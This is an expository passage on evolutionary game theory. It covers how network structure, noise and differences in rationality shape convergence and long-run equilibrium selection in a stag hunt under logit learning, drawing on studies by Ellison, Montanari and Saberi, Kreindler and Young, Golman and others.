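In the fully linked group, about a quarter of the people have to switch to hare, lowering their own payoff, before the rest have reason to follow. The chance of this falls exponentially with the size of the group. Returning to stag is far harder. A fully linked group of eleven would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ time units to go from all-hare to all-stag.

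In the ring, a single error can be enough to spread hare hunting. A hunter with one stag neighbour and one hare neighbour does better to hunt hare, because only half his neighbours hunt stag and the threshold is two thirds. A lone hare hunter may well change back at his next revision, but about 63 per cent of the time his neighbours join him first and the run of hare hunters keeps growing, by about 0.85 people per unit of time at each end. Making the ring longer doesn't slow the change, because errors start new runs all along it, but a short ring takes a little longer because the first lasting error tends to come later.

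In 1993, Glenn Ellison compared a population where everyone interacts with everyone else to one where people on a circle interact only with those nearby, using uniform mistakes instead of logit choice. He found that play converges very slowly in the fully connected population and very quickly on the circle. He concluded that history determines the outcome when everyone interacts, while evolutionary forces may determine it when people interact only with their neighbors.

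Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, extended the comparison to networks in general. For logit choice with a high β, they proved that the time to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium from the worst starting point grows as the exponential of β times a barrier. To find the barrier, one looks for the order of switching, one person at a time, that keeps the largest drop in potential along the way as small as possible. They found that the barrier depends on the kind of network:

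- If people have positions in space and links only to others nearby, the barrier stays bounded however large the population is.
- If everyone has k neighbours chosen at random, the barrier grows in proportion to the population, provided the risk-dominant action is not too strongly favoured. In the running game, this condition holds when k is four or more.
- "Small-world" networks combine local links with some random distant ones. If distant links are common enough, the barrier again grows in proportion to the population. If they become rare quickly enough with distance, it still grows, but possibly much more slowly, because small, tightly knit groups can hold out at the end.

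Two networks can differ greatly in how long they take to reach all-hare even if everyone in both has the same number of neighbours. In a ring where everyone is linked to the two nearest people on each side, two adjacent hare hunters are enough to win over the next person along, who sees two hare hunters among four neighbours. In a random network where everyone also has four neighbours, someone next to a small cluster of hare hunters usually has only one link to it and sees three stag hunters, so he stays with stag. The time to reach all-hare therefore grows exponentially with population size in the random network but not in the ring. The low-β theory does not distinguish between the two networks, since both are regular with the same number of links.

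*Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection* (Kreindler and Young, 2011) points out that diseases, unlike changes in hunters' behaviour, spread quickly in well-connected networks and slowly in localised ones. One contact can be enough to infect someone, but a hunter compares how many of his neighbours are hunting stag and how many are hunting hare, and distant links mostly connect him to people who haven't changed.

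They also note a limitation of Montanari and Saberi's method, which lets noise go to zero. With hardly any noise, even the first error takes an extremely long time, so a bounded barrier means only that the wait doesn't grow with the population. The figure of 14 units for the ring doesn't depend on the zero-noise limit, since it is for β = 5.

Maddux and colleagues prove an upper limit on the time needed in any potential game where each player has at least four actions. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the number of steps needed to come close to the highest potential grows no faster than about exp(4β). The β they require increases with the number of players, so the total time can grow exponentially with that number. They explain that this exponential growth is unavoidable without further assumptions, because some potential games encode very hard optimisation problems. In a stag hunt, the state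 with the highest potential is obvious, and the delay comes from the losses people must accept to reach it.

### When noise makes a well-mixed population fast

Fast change doesn't require local links if there is enough noise. Kreindler and Young study logit choice in a well-mixed population and find a critical noise level above which the waiting time stays bounded, however many people there are. Below that level, the waiting time grows exponentially with the number of people. The less favoured equilibrium disappears at the critical level, which is β ≈ 3.11 in the running game. With more noise than that, the average movement of choices carries the population to hare without any unlikely run of errors.

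Moderate noise is enough. At β = 3.11, someone in an all-stag group picks hare about 4.3 per cent of the time. The required error rate rises as the threshold falls towards one half, but it never exceeds 12 per cent, so that rate is enough in any game of this kind with a risk-dominant equilibrium. Kreindler and Young estimate that with an initial error rate of about 5 per cent, most people adopt the risk-dominant action within 20 to 50 revisions each, similar to the time under local interaction.

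Their result also covers people who never err but have fixed differences in taste. If tastes vary enough, hare can spread without any new random choices. The hunters who like hare most switch to it first, which makes it attractive to those who like it slightly less, and so on.

Limited information can have the same effect. Kreindler and Young describe a 2001 result by William Sandholm, in which people choose the best reply to what a few randomly chosen others are doing. In the running game, a hunter who looks at two others hunts stag only if both of them do. The share of stag hunters then follows

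dx/dt = x² − x

which is negative everywhere between 0 and 1. A population that starts with 95 per cent hunting stag falls below one half in about three units of time, without any errors. If the same people could see everyone's choices, all of them would hunt stag. Each hunter here has only two contacts at a time, as in the ring, but the contacts change at every revision, so no local clusters form.

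### Reliable or quick

When payoffs add up over neighbours, dense links have the same effect as a high β. The population settles on the risk-dominant outcome more reliably but takes longer to reach it.

Suppose everyone in a group is linked to everyone else, and every link has β = 0.05. In a group of 61, each person has 60 neighbours, so the group behaves like the well-mixed population with β = 3 described earlier, which takes about 16 units of time to fall from all-stag to the threshold. In the long run, all 61 hunt hare at once about 86 per cent of the time. In a group of 101, the combined β is 5. In the long run, all 101 would hunt hare at once 99.5 per cent of the time, but starting from all-stag, they would take more than a hundred billion units of time to get there.

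Local links avoid most of this conflict. With averaged payoffs and β = 5, a ring of 100 hunters also spends about 99.5 per cent of its time at all-hare. Starting from all-stag, it gets most of the way there within a few dozen units of time. An organiser who wants the risk-dominant outcome soon and reliably should therefore prefer tight local clusters to the same number of links scattered at random.

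In the running game, that advice would harm the hunters. At β = 5, a group of 100 that already hunts stag would keep doing so almost indefinitely if everyone watched everyone else, but would stop within a few dozen revisions if they were linked in a ring. If the payoff from a joint stag hunt is 6 instead of 4, stag becomes risk-dominant and local links help the hunters. At β = 3, half the members of a long ring that starts at all-hare are hunting stag after about 28 units of time, while a fully linked group of 100 would be stuck at hare for more than 10²³ units.

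## What changes in a large population when its members differ in rationality?

When people in a large well-mixed population have different values of β, the running game still has one or three logit equilibria, or two in a borderline case. But the differences make stag hunting harder to sustain. If everyone has β = 4, there is an equilibrium where 97.6 per cent hunt stag. If half the people instead toss a coin (β = 0) and the other half have β = 8, the average is still 4, but the only equilibrium has 25 per cent hunting stag. These are the half of the coin tossers whose coins came up stag, while everyone with β = 8 hunts hare.

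### One equilibrium or three

Suppose a share wₖ of the population has rationality βₖ. Everyone faces the same share x of stag hunters, so the chance that a randomly chosen reviser picks stag is the average of the groups' logit responses. At an equilibrium this average reproduces x:

x = Σₖ wₖ / (1 + exp(−βₖ(3x − 2)))

The logit dynamic also reduces to a single equation. Each group moves towards its own response to x, and adding up the groups makes dx/dt equal to the right-hand side above minus x. The total share therefore rises where the average response curve is above the diagonal and falls where it is below, as in a population with one common β.

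The number of equilibria follows from the shape of the average response curve. Each group's response is convex (it bends upwards) for x below 2/3 and concave (it bends downwards) for x above 2/3. The bend changes at the same point for every β because all groups are indifferent at that threshold. Averaging preserves convexity and concavity, so the average response has the same shape.

Equilibria occur where the average curve meets the diagonal. At x = 0 the curve is above the diagonal, since every group with a finite β sometimes picks stag. At x = 2/3 it is at 1/2, which is below the diagonal. The curve is convex between these points, so it crosses the diagonal exactly once, and there is always one hare equilibrium. At x = 1 the curve is also below the diagonal, because some people still pick hare. Between x = 2/3 and x = 1 the curve is concave, so it can miss the diagonal, touch it once or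 cross it twice. The population therefore has one, two or three equilibria, and it has two only if the curve just touches the diagonal.

This proof works for any distribution of β, including a continuous one, and for other noisy choice rules with the same bend, such as the probit. But it applies only to a well-mixed population. Suppose the coin tossers and the careful hunters from the example above meet only their own kind. The careful half can then keep hunting stag almost all the time, which raises the total share of stag hunters from about 25 per cent to about 75 per cent and average payoffs from 1.94 to 3.12.

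Wang, Phi and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Graphon Design for Human-Machine Coordination under Bounded Rationality*, study how best to distribute a fixed density of links within and between two such groups, which they call humans and machines. The machines have the higher β. They assume that each member's β, multiplied by the share of the population that member is linked to, is small enough to guarantee a single equilibrium. In a fully linked population playing the running game, this means that no member's β can exceed 1.33. They prove that when stag is risk-dominant, any locally best design needs only three link probabilities: one among humans, one among machines and one between the two groups. Their assumption rules out the benefit of separation in the example above, where keeping the groups apart preserves a second equilibrium.

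### Why a spread of rationality works against stag

If everyone else hunts stag, a person with β = 4 does so 98.2 per cent of the time. Raising that person's β to 8 adds less than two percentage points, while lowering it to 0 takes away 48. The gain from one hunter with a higher β therefore doesn't offset the loss from another whose β is equally far below 4.

The general argument uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a concave function is at most its value at the average. For a fixed x above 2/3, stag has the higher payoff, and the chance of choosing it is a concave function of β. Spreading β around the same mean therefore lowers the average response curve everywhere above 2/3. The two crossings in that region move towards each other, so the stag equilibrium has fewer stag hunters and the boundary of its basin is higher. Below 2/3, the chance of choosing stag is a convex function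 of β, so the same spread raises the curve and the hare equilibrium has more stag hunters.

| Population (average β = 4) | Hare equilibrium (share hunting stag) | Boundary | Stag equilibrium (share hunting stag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 4 | 0.034% | 76.5% | 97.6% |
| Half at 2, half at 6 | 0.95% | 79.1% | 88.2% |
| Half at 0, half at 8 | 25.0% | none | none |

If the population is split into two equal halves, one with rationality above 4 and the other below it by the same amount, the stag equilibrium disappears once this spread exceeds about 2.2. A wider spread adds stag hunters at the hare equilibrium, but too few to make hunting stag worthwhile. Average payoffs there fall from 2.00 to 1.94 as the spread grows from zero to the largest value in the table.

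A spread in β can only lower the curve above the threshold, so no population with an average β below 3.11, the minimum when everyone has the same β, has a stag equilibrium. An average above 3.11 does not guarantee one. If half the people toss coins, the other half need a β of about 16.7 to sustain stag hunting, which makes the average about 8.4. If two thirds or more toss coins, there is no stag equilibrium even when everyone else is perfectly rational, because at least a third of the population is always hunting hare.

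Making some people more rational without making anyone less so has the opposite effect. It raises the curve at points above the threshold and lowers it at points below, which makes both equilibria purer. If the payoff from a joint stag hunt is 6 rather than 4, stag is risk-dominant, and a spread of β shrinks the basin of the hare equilibrium instead.

### What one fitted value hides

An analyst who sees only the total share of stag hunters might fit one β to the whole population. Golman (2011) proved in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality* that in a symmetric two-action game, the fitted β is always below the true average unless everyone has the same β or the two actions have equal payoffs.

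To prove this, suppose the better action's payoff is Δ higher than the other's. The fitted β has to match the population's average probability of choosing the better action. By Jensen's inequality again, this probability is lower than it would be for a person with the average β. Since the probability rises with β, the fitted β is below the average.

The size of the bias depends on Δ. When Δ is tiny, the response to β is nearly linear and the fitted value is close to the average β. When Δ is large, the more rational members rarely err, so nearly all the errors come from the least rational. Golman shows that the fitted value then approaches the lowest β in the population.

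In the population where half the members have a β of 2 and half have a β of 6, the payoff from stag is 0.65 higher than from hare at the stag equilibrium, and the fitted β is 3.11. At the hare equilibrium, the payoff from hare is 1.97 higher than from stag, and the fitted β is 2.36. The people and the game are the same, and the true average β is 4. The stag equilibrium is stable, with 88 per cent hunting stag, but an analyst who observed only the hare equilibrium would conclude that stag hunting could not survive in this population, because 2.36 is below the critical value for a common β.

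Golman illustrates the problem with data from an experiment by Melvin Guyer and Anatol Rapoport, in which 214 people played a game where one action always paid 1 more than the other. They chose the better-paying action 90 per cent of the time, which implies a common β of 2.20. But two equally sized groups with β = 1.52 and 3.85 would also produce the same 90 per cent, as would groups with β = 1.39 and 461. If all payoffs were a hundred times smaller, the population with β = 1.39 and 461 would appear to have a common β of 108.

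More generally, an estimate from one two-action game does not restrict the estimate from another unless something is known about how people differ. Even so, if payoffs shrink, people should make at least as many errors as before, so the worse action in Guyer and Rapoport's game should be chosen at least 10 per cent of the time. With more than two actions, the downward bias appeared in 93 per cent of about 8,000 simulated cases, and the fitted value was on average 85 per cent of the true mean.

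One solution is to fit the average response curve directly. In a companion paper, *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents* (2011), Golman shows that a mixed population behaves like a population of identical "representative agents" who all follow this curve. If the fitted curve is correct, it also predicts the population's behaviour in other games. But the representative agent of a mixed logit population is not a logit chooser. For example, if half the people have β = 0 and half have β = 8, the chance of choosing stag levels off near 25 per cent when stag is much worse and near 75 per cent when it is much better, whereas a logit curve with any positive β approaches 0 and 100 per cent. The representative agent still chooses better actions more often, so the model remains testable.

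### What players know about each other's rationality

Under the logit dynamic, a hunter needs to know only how many others are currently hunting stag. Two strangers who meet once have no such count, so each must work out what the other is likely to do. *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) models this by giving each player a privately known β. Everyone knows the distribution from which the values are drawn and correctly predicts how a player with any given β would behave. The result is a heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium, and the paper proves that every finite game has at least one logit equilibrium of this kind.

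In the running game, two strangers drawn from the same population each expect the other to hunt stag with the average probability x. The equilibrium condition is therefore the same as at the start of this section, so the results about the number of equilibria and the effect of a spread in rationality still apply. But players need much more knowledge to reach equilibrium, because they have to know how rationality varies among people they have never met.

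Rogers and colleagues also consider players who underestimate others. In this "truncated" version, a player correctly judges the relative numbers of people at each level of β up to some limit, but assumes that no one is above it. The limit rises with the player's own β. Rogers and colleagues give several reasons to expect such beliefs, including the effort of thinking through what more sophisticated players would do and evidence that people are overconfident about their relative skill.

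The truncated version connects logit choice to cognitive hierarchy theory, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004. In that theory, level-0 players choose at random, and each higher level plays the best reply to a mixture of all the levels below it. Rogers and colleagues obtain it from the truncated model by spacing the possible values of β evenly, starting at zero, and having each player take into account only people with lower values. As the spacing grows, everyone above level 0 approaches perfect best reply, and the model's predictions approach those of cognitive hierarchy theory for almost all games.

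The two kinds of belief lead to very different predictions in a stag hunt. A level-1 hunter thinks that everyone else tosses a coin, so he expects half of them to hunt stag and chooses hare. Hunters at level 2 and above expect even fewer stag hunters, so they choose hare too. If 22 per cent of people are at level 0, then 11 per cent hunt stag, and this is the only equilibrium however sophisticated the rest are. With correct beliefs, the same population could also have an equilibrium in which 89 per cent hunt stag.

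The stag equilibrium disappears because hunters ignore others like themselves. If there are only coin tossers and best repliers, and the best repliers know about each other, they can sustain stag hunting as long as fewer than two thirds of the population toss coins. These truncated beliefs are most plausible in a first encounter. In a group where people can see that nearly everyone hunts stag, a hunter would soon notice that his belief was wrong.

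### Can a population stay badly coordinated?

Evolutionary game theorists usually expect nearly everyone in a population playing a coordination game to end up choosing the same action. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2025), in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*, show that this can fail to happen when some people are much better informed than others. In their main model, revisers play the best reply to a random sample of others, as in Sandholm's model from the previous section, but some revisers take larger samples than others.

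The mechanism is easy to see in the running game. Suppose 55 per cent of hunters look at two others, and the remaining 45 per cent look at so many that they know the true share of stag hunters. As in Sandholm's model, a hunter who looks at two others chooses stag with probability x². As long as x is above 2/3, the well-informed hunters all choose stag, so

dx/dt = 0.55x² + 0.45 − x

This is zero at x = 1 and at x = 9/11, or about 82 per cent. All-stag is unstable. If 1 per cent of the population hunts hare, nearly 2 per cent of the small samples contain a hare hunter. As a result, about 1.1 per cent of all revisers choose hare, slightly more than the original 1 per cent. As hare hunters become more common, they more often appear together in the same sample, so their growth slows and stops at about 18 per cent of the population. At that point, 30 per cent of randomly matched pairs are mismatched.

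Differences in sample size are necessary for this result. Arigapudi and colleagues prove that when everyone has the same sample size of two or more, every mixed state is unstable. But in any symmetric two-action coordination game with a risk-dominant equilibrium, some combination of sample sizes produces a stable mixed state. In the running game, if some people have samples of two and the rest have very large samples, there is a stable mixed state when between 50 and 60 per cent have samples of two.

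The proof that there are either one or three equilibria does not cover this model, because the small-sample response x² is convex both below and above the threshold. The population above has four rest points. All-hare and the 82 per cent state are stable, while the boundary at two thirds and all-stag are unstable.

Arigapudi and colleagues also calculate an example with logit choice, to which the proof does apply. Members of each of two populations play only against members of the other. Two players earn 2.5 each if both choose the first action, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. The first action is better if more than 2/7 of the other population choose it. In each population, 55 per cent of people have a noise level of 0.55 (β ≈ 1.8) and 45 per cent have a noise level of 0.01 (β = 100). There is a stable state in which only 21 per cent of each population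 choose the first action, so a third of pairs are mismatched.

Having two populations does not add any equilibria here. Both have the same mix of people, and each person is more likely to choose the first action when it is more common in the other population. If the first action were less common in population 1 than in population 2, people in population 1 would see it more often and so choose it more often, which is a contradiction. The share choosing it must therefore be the same in both populations at any equilibrium, and must solve the single-population equation. That equation has exactly three solutions, at about 21, 27.5 and 99.4 per cent, of which the middle one is unstable.

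So the miscoordinated state replaces coordination on the second action, rather than being an extra outcome between two coordinated ones. The second action is risk-dominated, as stag is in the running game. In this state 79 per cent of people choose the second action, above the 71 per cent needed to make it worthwhile. The careful people all choose it, while the noisy ones choose the first action 38 per cent of the time. With the same two noise levels, the running game has a stag equilibrium in which 85.5 per cent hunt stag, and the hare hunters again come from the noisy group.

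The mix does let a population sustain more miscoordination without gross errors. With one common noise level, Arigapudi and colleagues find that a stable state in which at least 10 per cent of people choose each action requires a noise level of 1. At that level, 27 per cent of people would choose the first action even if everyone in the other population chose the second. In the mixed population, only 8 per cent would.

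If both sides choose each action in the same shares, random pairs are mismatched at most half the time, so most pairs can be mismatched only if the two sides behave differently. Arigapudi and colleagues give an example with a stable state in which 65 per cent of pairs are mismatched. The two sides prefer different outcomes, by a factor of 20, and half of each side look at three others while the rest look at 1,000. A stag hunt cannot produce such a state, because both hunters prefer the same outcome and lose the same amounts by leaving each equilibrium.

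### Where could the differences come from?

Arigapudi and colleagues suggest two reasons why harmful errors might persist in a population, even though the people who make them have an incentive to learn or drop out. In a housing market, for example, first-time buyers keep arriving and meeting experienced investors, so the share of poorly informed people stays roughly constant even if each of them learns. People also tend to trust small samples too much, so they see little reason to gather more information.

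A third possibility is that being less rational is an advantage. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of boundedly rational learning in games*, let β evolve. In their model, two players with fixed values of β play the same game many times. At each step, one of them compares the payoff they just received with the one the other action would have given, and switches with a probability that depends on the difference. Over a longer period, players whose β earns them more on average leave more offspring, who inherit that β with occasional small changes.

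This revision rule, called introspection dynamics, generally differs from logit choice because it compares the current action with only one randomly chosen alternative. With two actions, however, there is only one alternative, and the chance of ending up with each action is exactly the logit probability. The short-run part of the model is then log-linear learning by a pair whose members may have different values of β.

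In most prisoner's dilemmas, β rises without limit. Couto and colleagues found that in stag hunts where the safe action is risk-dominant, β can rise to a certain point, after which one part of the population becomes more rational and the other less. In their example, this split occurs at β = 3.01, with payoffs scaled so that joint cooperation yields 1 and joint defection yields 0. The same calculation for the running game, at its original payoffs, puts the split at about 1.17. When stag is risk-dominant, β keeps rising without a split.

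The reason for the split is clearest in the extreme case of coin tossers and near-perfect best repliers:

| Pair | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|
| Two coin tossers | 2.25 |
| Two best repliers | 2.00 |
| One of each | 2.63 |

Two best repliers almost always hunt hare together. A best replier paired with a coin tosser keeps copying the partner's last action, so the two hunt stag together 37.5 per cent of the time, hunt hare together just as often, and are mismatched the remaining 25 per cent. Each type does better against the other than against its own kind, so the rarer type has the advantage. If these were the only two types, the population would settle at 62.5 per cent coin tossers, with an average payoff of 2.39, so the split would benefit the group as well as the individuals.

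Erratic play helps here because the partner reacts to it. When a coin tosser hunts stag, a careful partner becomes more likely to do the same. Couto and colleagues expected this advantage to weaken in larger groups, though they still found splitting in some three-player games. In a large well-mixed population where people respond to the overall share of stag hunters, the advantage disappears because no single person's choices can change that share. A higher β then always gives a higher payoff unless the two actions have equal payoffs. In the population with half at β = 0 and half at β = 8, the average payoff is 1.63 for the coin tossers and 2.25 for the careful hunters, so selection of this kind would reduce the number of coin tossers.

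## Can differences in rationality change the long-run winner in a finite population?

Differences in rationality cannot change the long-run winner in the running game. A finite population that revises by log-linear learning spends at least as much time with everyone hunting hare as with everyone hunting stag, however β varies from person to person. But these differences do change the gap between the two times, and in some other games they change which outcome wins. The earlier results for finite populations relied on a formula in which the long-run share of each state was proportional to exp(β × potential), and that formula no longer holds when β differs between people.

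### Two hunters with different β

The formula relied on detailed balance, which means that moves between any two states are equally frequent in both directions. Two hunters with different rationality parameters, β₁ and β₂, cannot satisfy it. To see why, start with both hunting stag and follow the pair once around its four states:

1. Hunter 1 switches to hare.
2. Hunter 2 switches to hare.
3. Hunter 1 switches back to stag.
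4. Hunter 2 switches back to stag.

Under logit choice, the log of the ratio between the chance of a move and the chance of its reverse is the mover's β times the mover's payoff gain. For the four moves this gives −β₁, 2β₂, −2β₁ and β₂, which add up to

3(β₂ − β₁)

With detailed balance, each log ratio would equal the difference between the log shares of the two states. Those differences cancel around a closed loop, so the sum would be zero, which happens only if β₁ = β₂.

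If hunter 2 is the more rational, the pair goes round the loop more often in the order listed than in reverse, because the less rational hunter tends to switch first and the more rational one follows. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 2, the pair completes one net round about every 18.5 steps. *Priority Coordination Games* (2026) measures such failures of detailed balance by entropy production, which is the sum over all moves of the net flow times the log of the ratio of the flows in the two directions. For this pair, it is 0.32 per step. When both values of β are small, it is close to 9(β₂ − β₁)²/64, so slight differences in rationality make the formula only slightly inaccurate.

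Larger differences have a visible effect on what the pair does:

| β of the two hunters | Both hunt stag | Both hunt hare | Mismatch | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 22% | 61% | 17% | 2.37 |
| 0 and 2 | 33% | 38% | 28% | 2.52 |
| 0 and infinity | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% | 2.63 |

The last row shows the coin tosser and best replier from the previous section. When two players share the same β, whatever its value, they both hunt stag at most 26 per cent of the time.

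The long-run shares are easy to calculate for two hunters but much harder for larger groups. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on humans and machines, note that log-linear learning has no closed-form long-run distribution when β differs between people, citing a 2025 study by Rajab, Anubi and Vasconcelos. Without a formula, comparing networks means solving for the long-run shares on each one separately, and a group of 20 has over a million states. It is still possible to show which outcome wins in the long run.

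### Why hare keeps its lead

Two copies of the same group have the same links, and each person has the same β in both. Everyone starts by hunting hare. One list contains the people who hunt hare in the first copy, and a second list contains those who hunt stag in the second copy. The second list starts empty, so everyone on it is also on the first.

Now suppose that the same person revises in both copies, and that a share h of this person's neighbours are on the first list. In the first copy, hare's payoff advantage is then 3h − 1. In the second copy, at most a share h of the neighbours hunt stag, so stag's payoff advantage is at most 3h − 2. The person is therefore more likely to choose hare in the first copy than stag in the second, or equally likely if β = 0. If we use the same random number for both choices, anyone who joins the second list also joins the first, so everyone on the second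 list is always on the first.

Both copies follow the same rule, so they have the same long-run shares. All-hare is therefore at least as common as all-stag, and it is strictly more common if β is finite for everyone and positive for someone. The same goes for partial agreement, so in a group of eleven, it is more common for at least seven people to hunt hare than for at least seven to hunt stag.

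This argument works for any mix of β and any network. Some people can also revise more often than others, as long as the rate doesn't depend on their current action. But everyone must face the same payoffs, and hare must have the larger advantage in every such comparison. Ann and Bob don't meet the first condition because they valued their two meeting places differently, and their long-run outcome could depend on which of them was more rational.

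The three-person hunt described earlier fails the second. With a common high β, stag wins there, because the barrier to leaving all-hare is 0.36 per member of the group and the barrier to leaving all-stag is 0.52. Now suppose that 47 per cent of the group have rationality β and the other 53 per cent have 50β. Leaving all-stag takes errors by only about 47 per cent of the group, so the less rational members can bring it about by themselves. Leaving all-hare takes errors by just over 53 per cent, so some of the more rational members have to err too. Measured in units of the lower β, the barrier to leaving all-hare rises to 0.72 while the barrier to leaving all-stag stays at 0.52, so hare wins even though the payoffs have not changed.

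### When everyone becomes more careful in proportion

In the running game, we can judge how much unequal rationality matters at high β from how hard it is to escape each outcome. Suppose each person's rationality is β times a fixed number b, so that raising β makes everyone more careful in the same proportion. Give each error a weight equal to b times the payoff it loses. The chance of an escape then falls roughly as exp(−β × total weight of the errors it requires).

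The cheapest way out of either equilibrium is for the least rational people to err first. The first errors lose the most payoff, so they cost least when the people making them have the smallest b. If a more rational person erred before a less rational one, swapping the two would lower the total. Line up a large group of N from least to most rational, and let b(x) be the value of b for the person a share x of the way along. The two costs are

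leaving all-hare: N ∫₀^(2/3) b(x)(2 − 3x) dx

leaving all-stag: N ∫₀^(1/3) b(x)(1 − 3x) dx

The first is at least four times as large for any values of b. Substituting x = 2y turns it into

4N ∫₀^(1/3) b(2y)(1 − 3y) dy

and b(2y) is never less than b(y), since the people further along the line are at least as rational. With equal rationality the ratio is exactly four, as before. Inequality can only increase it.

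Suppose half the group have b = 0.5 and half have b = 1.5, keeping the average at 1. The resistance to leaving all-hare falls from 0.67N to 0.375N, and the resistance to leaving all-stag falls from 0.17N to 0.083N. Both equilibria become easier to leave because the people most prone to err do so first. Although the ratio of the two resistances rises to 4.5, the gap between them shrinks from 0.5N to 0.29N, and this gap determines how rare all-stag is. In a group of 100, all-stag goes from about exp(−50β) times as common as all-hare to about exp(−29β) times. The spread of rationality therefore makes all-stag much less rare, but all-hare remains the long-run winner.

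### When some people always toss a coin

The outcome can be different if some people never become more careful while others never err. Start with eleven hunters, some of whom always toss a coin while the rest have the same high β. A coin toss that comes up against the current equilibrium costs nothing in this calculation, since its chance is one half however careful the others become. Only the errors of the careful hunters count:

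| Coin tossers out of 11 | Cost of leaving hare | Cost of leaving stag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 7 or more | 0 | 0 |

Here "hare" and "stag" refer to what the careful hunters are doing, since the coin tossers never settle. If the careful hunters have a finite β, they can eventually leave either outcome, and hare always has the advantage. With two coin tossers and β = 20, the chance of leaving stag is roughly exp(−10), or one in 22,000, and the chance of leaving hare is roughly exp(−80).

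If the careful hunters never err, they can leave an outcome only when the table gives a cost of zero for leaving it. With three or fewer coin tossers, both outcomes therefore last forever, and which one the group settles on depends on its history. With four to six, the careful hunters can leave stag but not hare. Four coin tossers all hunt hare at once one sixteenth of the time. When they do, a careful stag hunter sees only six stag hunters among the ten others and switches. Eventually, enough careful hunters switch close together to make the change permanent.

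In a large group, the two boundaries for r, the share of coin tossers, are one third and two thirds. While the careful people hunt stag, the share of stag hunters can fall as low as 1 − r, which is below the threshold of two thirds only if r is above one third. While the careful people hunt hare, the share of stag hunters can rise no higher than r, so they keep hunting hare unless r is above two thirds.

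Between the two boundaries, the wait for a switch to hare can be long. In a group of 100 with 40 coin tossers, a careful stag hunter has reason to switch only when at least 34 of the 40 hunt hare, which happens about 0.0004 per cent of the time. With 50 coin tossers, at least 34 hunt hare about 0.8 per cent of the time. An infinitely large population would keep hunting stag in both cases, because its coin tossers would always split evenly.

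When more than two thirds of a large group toss coins, the careful people soon abandon stag, because the previous section showed that stag then has no equilibrium in an infinitely large population. A run of coin tosses that happens to favor stag can bring them back, but not for long.

If everyone's β grows in proportion, even the most careful people occasionally err, so given enough time they make whatever errors the coin tossers and other less rational members cannot supply. In the second case, some people are perfectly rational and never make those errors. A real group whose careful members err extremely rarely will look like the second case for as long as anyone watches it, even though hare would eventually win.

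### A single odd player

A coin tosser in an otherwise careful group is an example of what control theorists call a confused player. In *Robustness of Stochastic Learning Dynamics to Player Heterogeneity in Games*, Jaleel, Abbas and Shamma (2019) compare this type with a stubborn player, who never changes action. They call an outcome robust if it still describes the long-run behaviour of everyone except the odd player. They show that, under certain conditions, one player of either type can greatly alter the long-run behaviour of the rest of the population. In *Robustness of Learning in Games With Heterogeneous Players*, Akbar, Jaleel and colleagues (2023) likewise define robustness for a particular stochastically stable outcome, so the same learning rule can have robust outcomes in one game and fragile ones in another.

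In a well-mixed stag hunt, one odd player is usually not enough. A coin tosser in a group of eleven leaves hare with a cost of 5.7 against 1.2 for stag, as the table shows. Stubborn players are easier to analyse, because the others still have a potential among themselves. If s of the N hunters always hunt stag and the rest share a common β, the rest are all hunting stag

exp(β(N − s)(3s/(2(N − 1)) − 1/2))

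times as often as they are all hunting hare. This ratio is above 1 when s is more than a third of N − 1. One stubborn stag hunter is therefore enough in a group of two or three, and makes the two outcomes equally common in a group of four. A group of eleven needs four of them. At β = 5, the other seven are then all hunting stag about 33 times as often as they are all hunting hare.

One person can matter much more on a network. Suppose ten hunters each meet only the hunter at the centre of a star. If the central hunter always hunts stag, each of the ten hunts stag 99.3 per cent of the time at β = 5. If the central hunter chooses by coin toss, each hunts stag about half the time, because all ten keep adjusting to the latest toss. All-hare is not robust to either type of odd player at the centre. An odd player at the edge makes much less difference, because the central hunter then has nine ordinary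 neighbours.

Other learning rules are designed to find the outcome with the highest total payoff, which in the running game is all-stag. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) studies one in which players see only their own past actions and payoffs. A content player repeats the same action except for rare experiments. If the payoff changes, the player usually becomes discontent and tries actions at random, and is more likely to become content again when the payoff is high. In games where every group of players can affect the payoff of someone outside it, the rule leads to the highest total payoff as experiments become rarer. The running game meets this condition because even a hare hunter earns more when others hunt stag. In Skyrms's version, a hare hunter's payoff is the same whatever others do, so the guarantee does not apply.

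This rule fails if even one player chooses by coin toss. The tosses keep changing the others' payoffs, so nobody stays content and every combination of actions becomes equally common in the limit. Two hunters would then average 2.25 each instead of 4. One such player in a group of eleven disrupts log-linear learning much less, but the outcome it continues to favor is all-hare.

Shah and Marden prove that no rule based only on a player's own actions and payoffs can be robust to a single confused or stubborn player in every game of this kind. A stubborn player can remove the only way one player's choice affects another's payoff. In their three-player example, the first player then receives the same payoffs in two games that call for different actions, so cannot tell them apart. They suggest that a robust rule may require communication or coordination. They also show that a selfish player can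 gain by switching to another rule, but this matters less in the running game, where all-stag already gives everyone the highest possible payoff.

### Differences in how people reason

People can also differ in what they expect others to do. *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run* (Nax and Newton, 2022) keeps logit noise but lets players reason to different depths. A level-1 player expects everyone else to repeat their current actions, as in log-linear learning. A level-2 player expects the others to play their best replies to current actions, a level-3 player expects them to reason at level 2, and so on.

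Depth matters a great deal in the short run. Suppose one level-2 hunter is hunting stag and the other is hunting hare. Each expects the other to switch, so neither does. If they take turns to revise at β = 5, their mismatches last about 300 steps on average and take up 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.009 per cent for two level-1 hunters. Even so, both hunt hare 98.7 per cent of the time. As before, a hunter who expects the other to hunt hare errs much less often than one who expects stag, whether or not the expectation is correct.

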